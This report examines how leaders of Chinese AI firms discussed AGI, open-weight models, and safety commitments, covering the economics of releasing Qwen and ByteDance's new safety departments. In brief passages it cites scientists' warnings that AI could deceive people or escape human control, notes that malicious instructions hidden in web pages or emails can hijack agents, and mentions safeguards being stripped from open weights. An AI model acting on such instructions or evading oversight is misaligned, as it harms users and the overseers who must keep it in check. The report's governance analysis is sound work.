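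Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, discussed AGI at events other than the World AI Conference and the Boao Forum. In September 2024, at Alibaba's annual cloud conference, Apsara, he said that "true AGI" would need models with broader, more general knowledge and more complex reasoning. He also expected the cost of staying competitive to reach billions or even tens of billions of dollars, according to Alizila's *AliViews* (2024). These requirements don't include a test for deciding when AGI has arrived.

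At Apsara on 24 September 2025, Wu went beyond AGI to discuss artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans, and said that open models would create far more value in that era than closed ones. GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025), which uses his Chinese name, reported that he wanted Qwen to become the "Android system of the AI era". In November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he described three stages: the emergence of intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. The sources found for this report give no year from Wu for AGI or superintelligence, so his view cannot be compared directly with Robin Li's "more than 10 years".

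Tong took almost the opposite view at Davos in January 2026. According to Tencent Cloud, he said people imagine "one big super system" and call it AGI, but there are many kinds of models for different purposes. Li had expressed much the same doubt to *Time* two months earlier.

Each view suited the speaker's business. Tong was selling customers a choice of models. According to TMTPost's *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (2025), Wu told his Wuzhen audience that reaching superintelligence would take enormous computing power, which Alibaba Cloud rents out.

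Both may be atypical of Chinese developers. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology analyst who attended WAIC in 2026, found that Chinese developers generally took AGI to mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the idea of a conscious or godlike system. In Graylin's account, AGI arrives gradually because AI already does some human work, so it makes less sense to ask when it will arrive.

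### Who pays for an open model

Zhou and Robin Li disagreed about whether open models could match closed ones, but they differed more fundamentally over what a company should sell. Li wanted customers to pay for the model, while Zhou was willing to give it away if that brought in customers for the servers.

This works only if enough users rent the company's computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could sell a closed model to 1,000 businesses and make a profit of 10,000 yuan a year from each, or 10 million yuan in all. If it publishes the model instead, 10,000 businesses use it, and the company makes 5,000 yuan a year from each one that rents its computers. To make the same profit, it needs 2,000 of them, or 20 per cent, to rent. If only 5 per cent do, it makes 2.5 million yuan, three-quarters less.

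Wu's comparison with Android does not address this difficulty. Google gives Android away but earns money from the app store and services on most Android phones outside China. Qwen users have no comparable tie to Alibaba, because any cloud company can run the same weights.

The most detailed evidence on foreign users of Chinese models comes from opponents of those models. On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on American companies that use these models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's main examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

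Airbnb told the committees it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one could take six months. Both companies said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

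Zhou was therefore right that open weights would spread. Some American companies choose Chinese open models even though they can easily buy the best closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner attribute this to cost, customisation and near-best performance. This is evidence against Li's claim that closed models do better in a competitive business. But Alibaba earned nothing from Airbnb, which would belong to the 80 per cent in the example above.

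Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the committees said much of the use is hard to track. DoorDash's 25 families also include any on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs, so some may be little more than experiments.

The committees also said that China had begun to make money from its open models. Graylin's account partly supports this. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so developers increasingly depend on foreign customers who pay for online access. Open weights may advertise that paid service, even if companies like Airbnb never buy it.

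The committees said that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, which is a different problem for Alibaba's case. If they are right, Chinese open models get part of their quality from closed ones, and could fall behind if American companies found a way to stop the copying.

### Whether the best models will stay open

By 2025 open source was also official policy. Shanghai adopted a plan to strengthen it that year, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, so Ye's promise at WAIC suited his hosts as well as his customers. In his July 2026 keynote, Xi Jinping took up the argument about poorer countries that Alibaba had barely made at WAIC. He set out four points on China's contribution to AI, starting with a deeper strategy of openness, and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

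Xi did not promise that every model would be open. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and wrote part of Graylin and colleagues' collection, thinks he meant something broader that includes sharing know-how and infrastructure. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China read the speech as a sign that Beijing was not ready to give up open source, partly because open source could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

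Schaefer also said in DigiChina's collection that companies might stop publishing their best models because larger models cost more to train, so developers need more revenue from them, and because more capable models are riskier to release. Wu's forecast supports the point about cost, since a company that expects to spend tens of billions of dollars on the way to AGI will find it hard to give the results away. Robin Li told his staff something similar in April 2024.

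Alibaba had become more closed about some of its models by July 2026. Heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that this was a business decision and that the government had not pressed them to close their weights. But Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that month that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. The officials had met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including some not yet released.

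Graylin suggested three ways to reconcile these accounts. The labs might not have heard about the plan, officials might disagree among themselves, or the limits might be narrower than a general move to closed weights. Narrow limits seem most likely, because they would let Beijing hold back a few of the strongest models without contradicting Xi. Loke also saw little reason to expect a blanket ban. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's collection, could not tell whether officials feared that AI might act against human intentions or that foreigners would acquire Chinese know-how.

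Foreign companies would keep the weights they already have even if there were a ban or Alibaba changed its mind. Airbnb could keep using its current version of Qwen for years, but it has no contract entitling it to the next one.

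## What the companies said and signed on safety and governance

Press coverage of WAIC and Boao from 2023 to 2025 contains no warning from a leader of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu that AI could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. Their few recorded remarks about risk dealt with unreliable answers, customers' data and the extra work that open models require. Scientists and officials at the same conferences warned of much graver dangers. The press may have missed some remarks, since Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC 2025 alone.

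### What company leaders said

Tencent's Dowson Tong came closest to warning about AI itself when he spoke at WAIC in 2023 about the mistakes that general models make. He was also concerned about leaks of confidential data, and he proposed the industry models that Tencent was selling as the remedy for both.

At WAIC in 2024, Robin Li listed "security alignment" among the burdens of adapting an open model. He may have meant safety, or he may have meant the content control that the law requires. If he meant safety, the problem is bigger than he suggested, because some users will skip the work.

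The only remark found from Baidu's Shen Dou at Boao in 2025, in Beijing Review, was about the benefits of AI in industry.

In the available coverage, none of the leaders discussed misuse, loss of control or regulation at either venue, and the only remark on cybersecurity was Tong's point about leaks. Li discussed regulation less than two weeks before WAIC 2023, at the World Internet Conference's Nishan Dialogue in Qufu. China Daily (2023) reported that he called for comprehensive laws, institutions and ethical standards, and said that developers should prioritize preventing risks. He also wanted room for experiment and correction, to balance regulation with innovation.

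### What others said on the same stages

On 5 July 2024, Baidu's former president, Ya-Qin Zhang, spoke at a WAIC forum hosted by Concordia AI. He listed his main concerns as loss of control, misuse, robots and the threat AGI might pose to human existence. According to Concordia AI (2024), he proposed five measures: stricter rules for riskier systems, ways to identify AI-generated content, red lines, better international communication, and 10 per cent of AI research and development effort for safety.

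Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a one-third share for safety, compared with Zhang's 10%. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety would advance at the same rate as capability. None of the four companies' leaders is on record proposing a figure.

In 2025, the warnings reached WAIC's most prestigious sessions. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, devoted one slide of his Main Forum keynote to safety. He argued that AI was already showing some ability to improve itself. Once it controls its own training, he said, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

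Zheng Nanning also warned that rushing AI into use gives a company or country only a temporary advantage and probably weakens human oversight. This was awkward for the cloud executives, whose speeches urged businesses to adopt AI. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, that April.

Yu Xiaohui warned the plenary on development and safety that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that tests AI models and helps write standards. Premier Li Qiang said at the opening ceremony that humans should always control AI.

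At Boao in March 2024, the AI researcher Stuart Russell said that how to live safely with AI was still an open question, as Cheng reported. He was on a panel called "AIGC Reshaping the World" (AIGC means AI-generated content) with two company executives. Liu Cong of iFlytek wanted more attention to social and ethical risks, and Frank Meng, Qualcomm's chairman in China, called for international cooperation and common standards, according to Xinhua's *Experts at Boao forum express optimism about AI but urge oversight* (2024).

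Lu Jinghui, chief security officer of the phone maker vivo, joined a separate Boao panel on AI governance that week, according to CGTN's *Live* (2024). He returned in 2025 and said the industry must care about safety as well as innovation and that governance should adapt quickly, according to Huanqiu. His remarks were mild, but they show that a technology company could talk about risk at Boao.

### The AI Safety Commitments

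According to Chen and colleagues, Jiang Xiaojuan, a former senior official at China's cabinet, complained at Boao in 2025 that many principles of AI governance had never got beyond discussion. Chinese companies had already tried to go further on 24 December 2024, when 17 of them endorsed the AI Safety Commitments launched by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body close to CAICT.

The first five commitments are to fund dedicated safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data, secure hardware and software, and be more open to outside scrutiny. Testing includes red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The sixth commitment was originally to advance research on frontier safety, especially for agents and for robots and other AI with a physical body.

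Alibaba and Baidu signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It is unclear whether Tencent or ByteDance did. Honor, vivo, ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had joined by July 2025, bringing the total to 22. If Tencent or ByteDance was on the list by then, it must have been an original signatory.

The organisers published a revised version of the commitments at WAIC in July 2025. They broadened the sixth commitment to cover preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. The assessment of abuse brought the commitment closer to Yu's concern about weapons. But the new text did not define the frontier risks, and it no longer mentioned agents and robots. A new seventh commitment covers joining international discussions and sharing ways to identify and reduce risk. Thirteen Chinese companies have also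 signed separate commitments on agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Nothing binds the signatories, but CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they organised their safety teams and what data they used in tests, and pointed to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. This produced a website with short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. Readers cannot learn from the summaries how many people work on safety at Alibaba, which dangerous abilities Baidu tests for, or whether either company has ever delayed a model.

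The commitments also put less emphasis on risk thresholds than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Three Chinese firms signed the Seoul commitments. A developer sets a threshold by naming a level of danger in advance and saying what it will do if a model reaches that level. For example, a company might promise not to publish a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. An outsider can check whether the company kept that promise much more easily than a promise to test "rigorously".

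The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised the plenary where the new version came out. Its founders had announced it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. An official of China's economic planning commission confirmed at the plenary that the association had government support. The founding members that Concordia AI lists are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, and include none of the four companies.

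### Why the companies said so little

One explanation is that the companies treated safety as a matter of obeying the law. Yang (2026) writes in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* that teams building large models in China mostly left safety and alignment to the company-wide compliance system. Official testing also focused on compliance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

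If safety means compliance, executives have little reason to give speeches about it, because every company must obey the law and the regulator decides whether it has. Weapons and runaway AI would then be left for scientists to discuss, which fits the membership of CnAISDA. Treating safety as compliance also fits Li's remarks in Qufu, where he asked the state for rules that would leave companies room to innovate.

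The other explanation is that the companies worried in private but thought these events were a poor place to say so. If an executive tells ministers and customers that the company's next model might help a terrorist, the company risks an inspection and frightens buyers. Such concerns are easier to raise in technical work or behind closed doors. One workshop held alongside WAIC 2025, on early warning and crises involving advanced AI, included people from industry and barred participants from revealing who had said what.

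In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a method for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisor. They had two strong models debate each other and found that this helped a weaker model become a better supervisor. Later that year, Alibaba published a report on its alignment measures, red teaming and content screening, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Alibaba also contributed to the government-backed AI safety framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

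Private worry can explain why executives did not criticise their own products, but it explains less well why they didn't repeat, even in general terms, what the premier and a ministry think tank had said openly. It was also possible for someone from a Chinese AI company to go further. In July 2025, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement by scientists meeting alongside WAIC that warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control.

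DAMO's paper shows that some of Alibaba's researchers took the problem seriously, but it is weak evidence about the company's leaders. So for 2023 to 2025, compliance explains the silence better, especially for the cloud executives, whose job was to sell. Both explanations could still be true of different people in the same company. Better evidence would be a company delaying or withholding a profitable model because of a danger that no law yet covered, but no such case from those years is publicly known at any of the four.

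### ByteDance's safety departments

ByteDance's leaders are not on record at either venue, but the company has since made the most visible change. In August 2026 it set up a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed and Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October Seed created its own department, Alignment and Preparedness, which combines an existing "Responsible AI" team with some of the people who worked on chat. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui.

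Seed's new department writes rules for how models should behave, trains models to follow them, tests for dangers and monitors models in use. An internal email listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Yu had also raised at WAIC. According to Yang, Seed is the first leading Chinese AI laboratory to set up a separate department for this work.

Seed is recruiting 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promises the team as much computing power, roughly, as the teams building its most advanced models. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) called the announcement a rare public disclosure for a major Chinese developer. Ten is a small number of hires, but the size of the existing team is not public, so outsiders cannot compare the total with Ya-Qin Zhang's 10 per cent.

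Seed said it made the change because safety now determines whether a company can deploy its models at scale. A chatbot's bad answer may embarrass its owner, but an agent with access to files and payment systems can do damage before anyone notices. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page or an email may be enough to cause such damage. ByteDance has a lot at stake, as the journalist Zheng Jiayi reported in *字节Seed单设安全部门* that Doubao had 382 million active users in June 2026.

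Compliance probably played a part too. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidance requiring that users have the final say over an AI agent's decisions and that agents stay within the permissions they receive. According to Zheng Jiayi, the guidance also covers attack detection and outside testing. It does not seem to cover weapons, so ByteDance appears to have gone further than required on that subject.

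ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department can demand more tests or delay a model that fails them. Zheng Jiayi contrasts this with Anthropic's policy, which requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. If ByteDance's department has neither power, it can only advise the people who want to release the model.

Officials had also become more outspoken by then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. Version 3.0 of the national AI safety framework came out the same month. A cybersecurity standards committee published the first version in 2024, and even that one had provisions for preventing a loss of human control, so a company leader who raises the subject at WAIC in 2027 will only be repeating official policy.

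### Whether open weights are safe

Publishing Qwen, Alibaba's main contribution to AI, raises a safety problem that the company's speakers are not on record as discussing at WAIC. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that anyone can modify an open-weight model and that users can often remove its safeguards easily. He counts Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills.

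A company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can block it for every user at once. Alibaba can publish a safer Qwen, but it can't remove the old one from other people's computers. This is a better argument for closed models than any Robin Li made at WAIC in 2024, though he came close when he mentioned alignment.

Openness also has safety benefits. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued at the WAIC 2024 safety forum that openness leads to better datasets and lets scientists check each other's work. Outsiders can study the inner workings of an open model, but they usually see only the answers from a closed one. CAICT has tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. But finding a flaw in an open model does not fix the copies already in use, and it may help attackers exploit them.

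Developers could try to remove dangerous knowledge before they publish a model, or design the model so that users cannot easily retrain it. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against people determined to get around them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that it is too early to dismiss the methods, and that Alibaba and other open developers must put as much effort into safety as into openness.

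*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that it can reduce the risks effectively. Under this rule, Alibaba would have to show its evidence before each release. The 43 generic practices would not be enough, because they contain no results for any particular model.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that the Chinese government has so far tolerated the risk, since Chinese developers were able to publish DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out the day before Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC in July 2026, and briefly beat Anthropic's best model on a ranking for website coding. In the speech, Xi encouraged open source but also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), which suggested that limits might now be necessary.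 Earlier that month, analysts had told the *South China Morning Post* that a change in regulation could be close, according to Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026).

China had new export controls on AI by the end of October, but Concordia AI's newsletter judged that they would not end open-weight releases. Developers have also begun to limit their releases slightly on their own. In September, the newsletter reported that GLM-5.3, a successor to one of the models Beijing had let through, came out in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to find dangerous abilities before the weights are public, but it doesn't help with those that people discover afterwards.
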